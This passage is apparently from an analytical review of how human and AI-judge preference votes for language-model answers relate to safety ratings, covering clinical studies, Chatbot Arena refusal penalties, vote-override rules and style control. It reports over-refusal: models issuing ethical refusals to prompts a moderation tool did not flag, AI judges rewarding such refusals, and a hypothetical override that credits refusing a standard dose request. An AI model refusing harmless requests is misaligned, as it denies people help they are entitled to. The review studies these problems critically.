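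| Criterion | Preferred answer rated higher | Equal | Preferred answer rated lower | Preferred answer rated higher, when ratings differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Uncertainty management | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

Most of the votes without an advantage are therefore ties in the ratings, which are common on a five-point scale. Suppose 5% of a model's ratings are −2, 10% are −1, 15% are 0, 40% are +1 and 30% are +2. The mean is then 0.8 and the failure rate is 15%, much like several models in the study. Two ratings drawn independently from this distribution would tie 29% of the time. Real pairs should tie more often, because both answers respond to the same question and an easy question tends to get two safe answers.

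When two answers are equally safe, voters have to choose between them on other grounds, which is reasonable. Elhassan and colleagues don't report how many of the equal pairs consisted of two dangerous answers. That number and the share of preferred answers that were failures would be the most useful figures the data could give a hospital.

When all the available safety criteria are considered, the share of votes in which the preferred answer was not rated higher on any of them falls to 19.8%. This includes pairs with equal ratings on every criterion, so the figure also doesn't measure how often clinicians chose the worse answer.

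The contradiction rates include mild cases. If a clinician preferred an answer rated +1 to one rated +2, the vote counts as a contradiction even though both answers are acceptable, just as it would if the preferred answer were rated −2. The 4.0% is therefore an upper limit on how often clinicians chose a harmful answer over one they considered harmless. A vote can contradict the ratings on harmlessness, accuracy or both, so between 4.0% and 6.1% of votes contradict at least one of the two.

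These low rates may also overstate how well votes reflect safety. A clinician who has just chosen an answer may rate it generously to be consistent, or may form one general impression that influences both the vote and the ratings. Ratings of the same answers by a second clinician who hadn't voted on them would probably disagree with the votes more often. The study doesn't measure how much more often, because it compares each vote only with the voter's own ratings.

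### How agreement in the votes can produce an unsafe ranking

Clinicians rarely vote against their own safety ratings, yet they ranked a model with an 18.0% failure rate first. Differences in the questions each model faced could explain some of this, but it can happen even when all the models face the same questions.

Suppose clinicians compare models A and B on 100 cases and, as in the study, give the two answers equal harmlessness ratings in 42 of them. In the other 58, B's answer is safer in 33 and A's in 25. If clinicians prefer the safer answer 93% of the time, B wins about 32 of these 58 votes and A about 26. But A wins 30 of the 42 cases with equal ratings because its answers are better organised. A therefore wins the overall vote by 56 to 44, although B's answer was safer more often.

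In this example, votes between answers with equal safety ratings decide the order of the models, but those votes carry no information about which model is safer. Vote counts also don't reflect severity, because a model loses one vote whether its answer is dangerous or only slightly less complete than its rival's.

### What predicts a clinician's vote

Elhassan and colleagues also asked which differences between two answers best predict the vote, and fitted four logistic regressions to find out. The first used differences in accuracy and harmlessness ratings, which they call the safety signal. The second used differences in length and in the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, which they call the surface signal. The third used differences in refusals and escalations, which they detected with text rules. The fourth used all of these differences.

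They measured each fit with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model) / (log-likelihood of a model that knows nothing)

Here the uninformed model gives each answer an even chance. A pseudo-R² of 0 means that the features predict votes no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that they predict every vote with certainty. The probability that the regression typically gave to the answer the clinician chose (the geometric mean over all votes) equals 0.5 raised to the power 1 − R².

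| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All features | 0.731 | 83% |

They conclude that surface features outweigh safety, accounting for 51.6% of the explained preference compared with 48.3%. They get these shares by dividing each group's pseudo-R² by the sum of all three groups' values, but the groups overlap heavily. The values for safety and surface features add up to 1.139, while all the features together reach only 0.731. Adding the other features to the safety ratings raises the pseudo-R² by 0.180, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises it by about 0.143. The remaining 0.408, more than half of the total, could be attributed to either group. With this much overlap, the 0.037 gap between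 safety and surface features is weak evidence of what clinicians care about.

The label "surface" is also doubtful, because completeness and clarity can affect safety. An answer about chest pain that leaves out when to call an ambulance is dangerous because it is incomplete. Under the rubric, omitting key constraints is grounds for a −1. A reader may also misread an unclear dose. Of the three features, only length is plainly superficial, and the study gives no separate figure for it.

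Another finding from the study may explain why the groups overlap. Answers that failed on accuracy or harmlessness also got lower ratings on all the other criteria, including clinical reasoning and the handling of uncertainty. These answers may have been bad in several ways, or clinicians may lower all of an answer's ratings once they find a serious error. Either way, a regression cannot neatly separate safety from general quality. But safety ratings alone predict clinicians' votes well, which is evidence against the idea that clinicians vote for polish and ignore danger.

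### Longer cases and longer answers

The preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones, and harmlessness failures occurred in 49.7% of long answers but only 22.6% of short ones. Difficult cases may both call for longer answers and cause more failures, so these figures don't necessarily show that verbosity wins votes at the expense of safety. Failures were also more common on long questions than on short ones, with harmlessness failures rising from 22.0% to 36.9% and accuracy failures from 23.7% to 38.7%.

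These harmlessness rates don't fit the results for individual models, the highest of which is 18.0%. A pooled failure rate is a weighted average of the models' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The model missing from the published table could explain the difference only if it failed on most of its answers. More likely, the two sets of figures count different things. One might count single ratings and the other might count answers that any clinician marked as a failure. Elhassan and colleagues don't explain the difference.

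The rates of cautious behavior are also inconsistent. Splitting the answers by question length gives escalation rates of 1.1% and 1.4% for the two groups, while splitting them by answer length gives 5.1% and 7.5%. The two pairs can't both describe the same set of answers under the same definition of escalation. The contrast between long and short may still hold within each split, but the rates themselves are unreliable.

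The answer-length split also suggests that votes may be more trustworthy for short answers. Models' preference scores had a rank correlation of 0.62 with accuracy and 0.25 with harmlessness among short answers, compared with 0.01 and −0.14 among long ones. Perhaps clinicians can check a short answer properly but have to rely on a general impression of a long one. With so few models, this is a hypothesis for another study to test.

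### What the clinical study establishes

The study's simplest finding, that a top-ranked model can be unsafe, holds despite the problems with the correlation and the pooled rates. GPT-OSS is an example, even if its cases were harder than those of other models.

The evidence suggests that clinicians' votes carry a good deal of information about safety when one answer is visibly safer, and that much of this information is lost when a ranking mixes those votes with all the others. It doesn't show that clinicians' votes reward unsafe answers or that safer models generally rank lower. The general public may be worse than clinicians at noticing which answer is safer, so these contradiction rates are weak evidence about votes from ordinary users.

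### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Ordinary users do notice one kind of safety behavior, refusals to answer, and tend to vote against them. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 arena contests, each with one prompt and two answers. He labeled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest with 88% accuracy. The classifier distinguishes ethical refusals, where a model declines because a request is harmful or inappropriate, from technical ones, where it lacks some ability or information, such as today's gold price.

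Ordinary answers won 36% of their contests, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Many contests were ties, including 41% of those with an ethical refusal. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their contests against ordinary answers. After controlling for the models involved and the answers' length and similarity to the prompt, Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

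Such a penalty can lower a model's leaderboard rank. If a tie counts as half a win, an ethical refusal averages 0.285 wins and an ordinary answer averages 0.515. A model that refuses one prompt in twenty would score about 8 Elo points lower than an otherwise identical model that always answers, and one that refuses one prompt in five would score about 32 points lower.

Not all of this penalty is a penalty on safety. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful content, and it left 70% of them unflagged. Many were jokes or questions about cheating in video games, where users had good reason to be annoyed. On flagged prompts, ethical refusals did somewhat better:

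| Prompt that received an ethical refusal | Contests | Win | Loss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |
| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Flagged as illicit | 443 | 15% | 34% | 51% |

Even on prompts about illegal activity, a refusal lost more than twice as often as it won. The smaller penalty may arise partly because both models are more likely to refuse a plainly harmful request, and a voter who sees two refusals will probably call a tie. The comparison between flagged and unflagged prompts does not adjust for this. The results for narrower categories are even less reliable because some contain only about 40 contests and two pairs of categories have exactly the same rates.

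Users minded warnings much less than refusals. Answers that raised an ethical concern but still helped won 38% of their comparisons, though only 27% against ordinary answers. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. Refusals that stayed closer to the prompt's topic also did slightly better.

Arena votes can't fully separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of the kind of request that prompts it. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) addresses this by using the randomness in how models generate text, since the same model will sometimes refuse a request and at other times answer a nearly identical one. It compares what users did next in chat logs from 15 models. The data allowed a precise estimate for 13 combinations of a model and a set of logs. In seven of these, a refusal made users less likely to continue the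 conversation, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. In the other six, there was no clear effect. Leaving a conversation is a different reaction from voting against an answer, so these figures can't be used directly to correct the arena's.

User preference is a poor test of whether a model was right to refuse. In an experiment reported in *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants were given a question with a benign or malicious motive and one of five kinds of response, from flat refusal to full compliance. They preferred full compliance whatever the motive. A person can therefore vote for a model that helps with a request they know is malicious.

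The same experiment suggests that preference and safety conflict partly because of how models refuse. Responses that gave general information without usable details drew less than half the negative reactions that flat refusals did. But models seldom respond this way by default, and they still often refuse in a style that users dislike. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), an analysis of 3,200 responses, most models justified refusals on ethical grounds, which blames the user.

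The refusal penalty affects some models more than others because developers set different policies. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, modeled arena votes and found that proprietary models give better answers but refuse more often. Weaker open models can therefore compete for users with risky prompts. On a leaderboard with many such prompts, the gap between the two groups will narrow for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ordinary answers.

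### Why refusals hardly matter in the clinical votes

In the clinical data, refusals and escalations together have a pseudo-R² of only 0.0002, partly because refusals are rare. In the breakdown by question length, they make up about 1.5% of answers. At most 3% of votes can therefore compare a refusal with an ordinary answer, so refusals could not explain many votes even if clinicians strongly disliked them.

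The rarity of refusals can't be the whole explanation, though. Ethical refusals won 14% of the arena contests that did not end in a tie. If clinicians had treated refusals equally harshly, the pseudo-R² would be about 0.013 even with refusals in only 3% of votes, some sixty times the actual value. Either clinicians minded refusals much less than arena users do, or the text rules for detecting refusals picked up many answers that weren't refusals.

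Clinicians may be more tolerant of refusals because of the kind of questions they ask. A doctor who asks about a treatment has a legitimate purpose, so a model has little reason to lecture them about ethics. When a model does decline, it may be because the case lacks essential information, and a clinician may see that as good judgement. This is a guess, because the study has no separate results for refusals of this kind.

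Votes and safety ratings thus disagree for different reasons in the two settings. Arena users vote against a model when they see it being cautious, sometimes rightly. In the clinical data, the models showed little caution to vote against. They refused or escalated about as rarely on long questions as on short ones, even though failures were 15 points more common on the long ones.

### AI judges and refusals

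Many evaluators now replace human voters with language models, which are cheaper and faster. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) supported this practice, finding that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. But a judge with a high overall agreement rate could still disagree with users about nearly all ethical refusals, because these make up only 2.7% of arena answers.

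In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, judge the same arena contests that users had voted on. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, against 8% with users. Part of this gap arises because AI judges seldom declare ties, which raises the win rate of every kind of answer. Leaving ties out gives a fairer comparison:

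| Type of answer | Share of decided contests won: users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical warning, but helps | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The AI judges' preferences are close to users' except on ethical refusals. Users like these least, whereas both judges prefer them to technical refusals. With controls for length, similarity and the opponent's type of answer, an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. Pasch suggests that the judges learned in training to value ethical refusals. His data fit this explanation but can't test it, because he did not observe how developers trained the judges. Both judges are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

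Switching from human voters to AI judges therefore changes how much a ranking penalizes refusals, even if nobody decides to give safety more weight. Models that often refuse will rank higher. This doesn't necessarily make the ranking safer, because most of the ethical refusals in these contests were responses to prompts that the moderation tool had not flagged, so an AI judge that favors them may be rewarding models for refusing harmless requests.

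## Overriding votes that conflict with safety ratings

An override uses a rater's safety ratings of two answers to decide whether to count their vote as cast. It changes only a few percent of votes, because clinicians seldom prefer the answer they rate as less safe. But each change has a large effect because it turns one model's win into a win for its opponent.

### How the flip rule works

Elhassan and colleagues start by subtracting ratings within each vote. For a criterion k, such as harmlessness, the difference is

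Δₖ = sₖ(preferred answer) − sₖ(rejected answer)

where sₖ is the clinician's rating, so a contradiction has a negative difference. The override then takes three steps:

1. Calculate Δ for harmlessness and for accuracy in every vote that has the ratings.
2. If either difference is negative, record the vote as a win for the rejected answer.
3. Refit the Bradley-Terry scores to the changed votes.

Suppose a clinician compares two answers about an insulin dose and prefers A, but rates A −1 for harmlessness and B +1. A's harmlessness rating is 2 points lower than B's, so the analyst records a win for B. If the clinician had rated both answers +1 on both criteria, the analyst would have kept the vote for A.

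Refitting can change the scores of models that had no flipped votes, because each model's score depends on its opponents' scores. When models are close, a few votes can also change their order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) studies this sensitivity by removing a small fraction of the votes, such as 1%, and checking whether the order changes.

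### Two versions of the rule

Elhassan and colleagues give the rule above in their methods section, but in the caption of the figure that shows the adjusted ranking, they describe an override for answers that clinicians "explicitly flagged as unsafe or inaccurate". The caption doesn't define a flag, but the natural reading is a rating of −1 or below, which the study counts as a failure everywhere else.

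The two rules give different results on many pairs. In these examples the answers differ only in harmlessness, and both are accurate:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Rule in the methods | Rule in the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | Flip | Keep |
| 0 | +2 | Flip | Keep |
| −1 | +1 | Flip | Flip |
| −2 | −1 | Flip | Unclear, because both fail |
| −1 | −2 | Keep | Unclear, because both fail |

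In the first row, the clinician chose a good answer with minor issues over a strong one. Flipping this vote penalises a model for an answer that would harm nobody. In the fourth row, flipping the vote rewards a model for an answer that still fails, though less severely. The caption's wording needs a further condition because of cases like the last row. If a flag on the preferred answer were enough to overturn a vote, the win would go to an answer rated −2, although the clinician had picked the less dangerous answer.

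The choice between the rules therefore determines what the adjusted ranking measures. Under the methods rule, a model loses wins whenever its preferred answers are even slightly less safe than the alternatives, while under the caption rule it loses them only when those answers fail. The published ranking doesn't include the number of flipped votes that involved a failure, so readers can't tell how much of the change in ranking comes from safety failures.

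### When harmlessness and accuracy conflict

The methods rule has a more serious flaw when one answer is more harmless and the other more accurate. Suppose a doctor asks when a patient can restart a blood thinner after surgery. Answer A lists the signs of bleeding to watch for but gives an outdated waiting time. Answer B gives the current waiting time but leaves out the warning signs. A clinician rates A higher on harmlessness and B higher on accuracy.

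The rule flips a clinician's vote whichever answer they choose, because B has the higher accuracy rating and A has the higher harmlessness rating, so the rejected answer always rates higher on one of the two. If 80 of 100 clinicians prefer A, the adjusted votes give B 80 wins and A's log-odds go from +1.39 to −1.39, an error that grows as more clinicians agree.

The rule also ignores how much the ratings differ. Suppose A has ratings of +2 for harmlessness and +1 for accuracy, while B has −2 and +2. If a clinician votes for A, the rule flips the vote to B, even though B is dangerous and only slightly more accurate.

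A vote on a conflicting pair contradicts exactly one of the two criteria, so votes on conflicting pairs can't exceed 6.1% of all votes in the clinical study. They are probably rarer than that, because answers that failed on one criterion tended to do badly on the others. Conflicts would be more common with more criteria. With K unrelated criteria that never tie, one answer would be better on all of them in only 2^(1−K) of pairs, or half of pairs for two criteria and an eighth for four. On the remaining pairs, the rule would reverse the rater's vote whichever answer they chose.

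An override should overturn at most one of the two possible votes on any pair of answers. An analyst can check this before collecting any votes by testing the rule on every possible combination of ratings. With two criteria rated on five-point scales, there are 25 possible sets of ratings for one answer and 625 combinations for two. The methods rule overturns both possible votes in 200 of these combinations.

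### Repairing the rule

One fix is to compare harmlessness first and consider accuracy only when the harmlessness ratings are equal. Answer A then wins the blood-thinner comparison whichever way the clinician voted. The drawback is that one point of harmlessness outweighs any amount of accuracy, so an answer with +2 for harmlessness and −2 for accuracy beats one with +1 for harmlessness and +2 for accuracy. That is hard to defend in medicine, where a false statement can itself cause harm.

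Another way to impose an order is to give each answer a single verdict. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, replace votes altogether with such verdicts when labeling training data. A language model first records facts about the prompt and each answer, such as whether the prompt asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight written rules turn these facts into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The answer with the better verdict is labeled as preferred, and pairs with equal verdicts get no label.

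Because each answer gets only one verdict, two criteria can't conflict. Lyu and Rahmani also used a solver to confirm that rules with different verdicts never apply to the same recorded facts, and anyone can recompute a label from the stored record. But a reproducible label can still be wrong. When a prompt asks for instructions on a sensitive topic, the rules class any substantive answer as harmful compliance, and the recorded facts don't distinguish dangerous instructions from a safe alternative.

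A second fix is to flip a vote only when the rejected answer's safety rating is higher by some minimum, such as two points. A preference for an answer rated +1 over one rated +2 would then stand. This makes sense because raters apply the scale unevenly, and a one-point difference may disappear if they rate the answers again. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) similarly keeps only training pairs whose risk scores differ by more than a set margin.

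Requiring a rating gap makes reversals on conflicting pairs rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If A leads by two points on harmlessness and B leads by two on accuracy, the rule still overturns a vote for either answer. It also misses some failures, because a vote for an answer rated −1 over one rated 0 stands.

The analyst can instead act only on failures. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, a method for training language models on preference pairs, apply such a rule to their data:

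| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keep |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discard |

For the clinical ratings, an analyst could call an answer unsafe if it scores −1 or below on either criterion. The blood-thinner vote would then stand if neither answer is unsafe. If exactly one answer is unsafe, the other wins regardless of the clinician's vote. This rule passes the test that the methods rule fails, and it is probably what the figure caption was meant to describe.

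Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, show what a swap implies about the value of safety. They subtract a penalty C from the reward of an unsafe answer:

r_safe = r − C·s

where r is the answer's helpfulness and s is 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise. When the preferred answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, the gap between them falls by C. The order reverses once C exceeds the original gap.

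Suppose 90% of voters prefer the unsafe answer, a gap of 2.197 in log-odds. A penalty of C = 1 reduces the gap to 1.197, and the unsafe answer would still win 77% of the votes. A penalty of C = 2.197 splits the votes evenly. Swapping gives the safe answer every vote, which no finite penalty can do. Kim and colleagues therefore set the reward of an unsafe answer to minus infinity. A hospital that adopts the swap decides that no amount of clarity or completeness can make up for a failure, and this decision depends heavily on the rubric's boundary between 0 and −1.

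Discarding pairs with two unsafe answers is harder to justify for a ranking than for training. Nguyen and colleagues drop these pairs because the ideal trained model would almost never produce either answer, so it has little to learn from their order. *Patching LLM Like Software* also discards pairs whose winner is above a fixed level of risk, so that training doesn't reward an answer merely for being the less harmful one. But a leaderboard ranks models that do produce such answers, and if the analyst discards the pair, the unsafe answers don't affect either model's score.

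### How thresholds create cycles

A minimum gap can produce a cycle even when the rater's preferences and ratings are perfectly consistent. Suppose a rater compares answers from three models to one question:

| Model | Rater's order of preference | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | First | 0 |
| B | Second | +1 |
| C | Third | +2 |

The raw votes put A first, B second and C third, and the safety ratings put them in the opposite order, with one point between each and the next. With a minimum gap of two points, the analyst flips only the vote between A and C. A still beats B and B still beats C, but C now beats A, so the adjusted votes form a cycle.

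If many raters judge the models this way, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score, as it does for any evenly balanced cycle. The override removes A's lead in preference without giving C any credit for being safer.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, analysed the same structure in people's choices. He imagined an employer who values intelligence far more than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer picks the higher-scoring of two applicants if their scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Each decision is sensible, yet the employer can prefer applicant x to y, y to z and z to x. An analyst who requires a minimum gap in safety ratings because raters are inconsistent can get the same kind of cycle.

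Tversky tested whether people behave like this. In one experiment, he offered students pairs of gambles from a series in which the chance of winning rose in small steps as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He expected some students to ignore small differences in probability and take the larger prize, but to switch to the better odds when the gambles were far apart. From 18 students, he selected eight who showed signs of this pattern and gave them each pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity. One took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the gamble with the best odds over the one with the largest prize 85% of the time.

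In a second experiment, 15 selected students chose between college applicants described by three scores. About 31% of the sets of three applicants produced cycles, compared with the 20% expected if the students' underlying preferences were transitive. None of the students realised their choices were circular, and some denied that they could be.

Psychologists still dispute how common such behavior is. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) wrote in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his statistics didn't allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people show the cycles predicted by a related threshold rule. This dispute matters little for an override, because a program that applies a threshold rule to votes follows it every time, whether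 or not people do.

With no minimum gap between ratings, the rule in the clinical study's methods section can create cycles. Suppose a rater ranks answer A above B and B above C. A and C are both rated +1 for harmlessness and +1 for accuracy, while B is rated +2 and 0. The rule reverses the vote for A over B because B is more harmless, and the vote for B over C because C is more accurate. It keeps the vote for A over C because their ratings are equal. A therefore beats C, C beats B and B beats A, although none of the answers is a failure.

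The failure-only rule avoids this. It sorts answers into safe and unsafe one at a time, places every safe answer above every unsafe one, and leaves the order within the safe group to the rater. If the rater's own order has no cycles, the adjusted order has none either. Comparing harmlessness first, then accuracy and then the vote avoids cycles for the same reason, as long as any difference in ratings counts. Cycles can arise when small differences are ignored, because several ignored differences can add up to one that counts. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) presents a general result by Yew-Kwang Ng that ignoring small differences on even a single criterion can leave A tied with B and B tied with C while C beats A.

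Some rules compare two options by adding up a continuous, increasing function of their difference on each criterion. Tversky also proved that, with three or more criteria, such a rule always avoids cycles only if every function is linear. To rule out cycles, an analyst who uses such a rule to trade off preference, harmlessness and accuracy, instead of ranking them in strict priority, therefore has to give every point of difference on a criterion the same weight, whatever the size of the gap.

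### Flipping, dropping or splitting the vote

Once a rule has identified a vote that contradicts the safety ratings, the analyst can flip the vote, remove it, or count it as half a win for each model. Suppose clinicians cast 100 votes on models A and B, and A wins 55. Eight of the votes for A and one of the votes for B contradict the safety ratings.

| Treatment of contradictions | A's wins | B's wins | A's log-odds |
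|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as cast | 55 | 45 | +0.20 |
| Flip | 48 | 52 | −0.08 |
| Drop | 47 | 44 | +0.07 |
| Count as ties | 51.5 | 48.5 | +0.06 |

Only flipping puts B ahead. A leads by ten votes before any treatment and has seven more contradictions than B. Dropping or splitting the contradictory votes reduces the lead by seven, to three. Flipping them reduces it by 14, because each flipped vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. With two models, flipping reverses the order when the difference in contradictions exceeds half the lead, while dropping or splitting reverses it only when the difference exceeds the whole lead. If both models had eight contradictions, none of the three treatments would change who leads.

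Flipping a vote that contradicts the safety rating assumes that the rating shows how the clinician should have voted. Dropping the vote assumes that it is worthless as evidence. Counting it as a tie assumes that the vote and the rating are equally good evidence and cancel out.

Dropping contradictory votes shifts the ranking towards easy questions, because contradictions involving failures can only occur on questions where at least one model gave a bad answer. Discarding a small share of the data can also remove much of what matters for safety. Lyu and Rahmani encountered a related problem when they tested their labelling system on 200 prompts. The language model's output was unusable for only eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm.

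Converting these votes to ties keeps the questions in the data but is misleading, because a clinician who preferred an unsafe answer did not find the two answers equal. If the model has a parameter for ties, like the generalised Bradley-Terry model in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), the converted votes would also raise the estimated chance of a tie for other pairs. An analyst who chooses this treatment should count each converted vote as half a win for each answer and keep these votes separate from real ties.

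In training, Kim and colleagues compare swapping the preferred and rejected answers with removing every pair whose preferred answer is unsafe. They conclude that removal is not enough and that training has to act against unsafe answers more directly. That conclusion concerns how a trained model behaves, whereas compiling a leaderboard involves no training. If the leaderboard is meant to describe preferences without rewarding failures, removing those pairs may be adequate. Swapping is appropriate only if the ranking is meant to penalise a failure more heavily than the loss of one vote.

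### Arguments for and against overriding votes

Unlike corrections imposed from outside, the override uses a safety judgement by the same clinician who cast the vote, about the same two answers. The analyst doesn't have to guess how much the clinician cares about safety or bring in a second rater who may apply the rubric more harshly. The override is also easy to audit, because the analyst can publish the changed votes with the ratings behind each change.

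Whether this justifies flipping the vote depends on why the clinician contradicted the rating. Elhassan and colleagues describe the override as a way to make the ranking "respect clinical trust rather than surface appeal", which assumes that presentation misled the clinician. That is plausible when a clearly written answer recommends a dangerous dose. But a clinician may know that the rejected answer is slightly safer and still prefer the other because it answers the question. The override then replaces the clinician's overall judgement with a judgement about safety alone.

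Evaluators could check whether flipping contradictory votes is justified by showing them to the clinicians who cast them and asking whether they want to change the vote, the rating or neither. If most changed the vote, this would support flipping, but if most defended it, the analyst should leave the votes alone. The check would take little work because only a few votes in every hundred contradict the ratings.

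Treating a one-point gap as decisive can also reward unhelpful caution. Suppose a doctor asks for a standard dose. One model declines to answer and gets +2 for harmlessness, while the other gives the right dose without a minor caveat and gets +1. The doctor prefers the second answer, but the methods rule flips the vote to the refusal. Overriding votes only when an answer fails on safety prevents this mistake, but strict rules can still favor caution. Kim and colleagues report that their trained models were almost perfectly safe but more conservative.

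The override also does nothing when two answers fail equally. If both recommend a fatal dose, both get −2, neither difference is negative, and the better-written answer wins. A rule that only reassigns wins between the two models cannot penalise both. Equal failures could affect many votes in difficult specialties. In the clinical study, 89.9% of the answers about ECGs failed on harmlessness or accuracy. If failures were independent, both answers would fail in 81% of pairs. The study's failure rates for individual models on ECGs are much lower, at 35% to 53%, but at a rate of 45%, both answers would still fail in about 20% of pairs under the same assumption.

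Finally, an override changes what the Bradley-Terry score means. In the example with 100 votes, flipping gives A a predicted win rate of 48%, although 55% of the clinicians chose A. The adjusted score no longer predicts how clinicians will vote, and it doesn't predict how often a model will fail either. An analyst can't check it against new votes in the usual way. Overriding the new votes too would allow the comparison, but good agreement would then partly come from applying the same rule to both sets.

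## Modelling votes and ratings together

An analyst can use safety ratings without changing any votes. One way is to add features of the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimate how much each feature contributes to a win. Another is to treat votes and ratings as two imperfect measurements of one hidden quality. With either method, an analyst who misinterprets the fitted scores can draw the wrong conclusions about safety.

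### Adding features of the answers

With one feature, the formula becomes

logit P(i preferred to j) = θᵢ − θⱼ + γ(zᵢ − zⱼ)

where logit P is the log-odds that i wins, z is the feature's value for each answer, such as its length, and γ is how much one unit of the feature adds to the log-odds. Maximum likelihood estimates γ and the scores together. With several features, each has its own γ.

Suppose models A and B each win half of their contests against each other, but A's answers are always one unit longer and γ is 0.25. The log-odds of A winning are zero, so θ_A − θ_B must be −0.25. If their answers were equally long, B would win 56% of the time.

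A regression can separate a model's strength from the effect of a feature only if the feature varies from one answer to the next. If z were each model's average safety rating, every value of γ would fit the votes equally well, because the scores could shift to compensate. Arena (formerly LMArena) has published an extension of Bradley-Terry that penalises large parameters, so it has a unique solution even in such cases. But the penalty, not the votes, would then determine how credit is divided between the model and the feature.

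### Style control in Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) used this method to investigate why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on the arena and Claude models so low. The regression included the length of each answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then normalised the results so that it could compare the coefficients:

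| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has the largest effect. If the normalised unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a length advantage of one unit gives an otherwise equal model a 56% win rate, equivalent to a lead of about 43 Elo points. Formatting appears to matter much more in a fit without length, probably because long answers contain more lists and headers.

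These adjustments changed the middle of the leaderboard considerably:

| Model | Raw rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o stayed in first place. Two experimental versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed in second, but Grok-2, which had tied with them, fell to fifth. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to seventh, while GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to 11th. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and it rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

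Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting control than from the length control, although length has the larger coefficient. How far each control moves a model depends on the model's style as well as on what voters reward.

LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational. A step-by-step explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. The regression may then attribute some of the improvement to length, and style control will remove that part from the model's score. LMSYS planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting directly.

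It also suggested words associated with refusals as a possible feature. Because this feature would record only that the model refused, it would remove much of the penalty that arena voters impose on needless refusals as well as justified ones.

### Tone, loading time and Arena's current controls

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emojis and the tone of the answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the new ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. The coefficient for length was still by far the largest at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. Emojis had almost no effect (−0.004).

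Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to prompts such as requests for a "roast". These win rates do not adjust for which models wrote the answers, but they suggest that a model is at a disadvantage when it calmly tells a user to go to hospital. Controlling for tone would partly offset this disadvantage.

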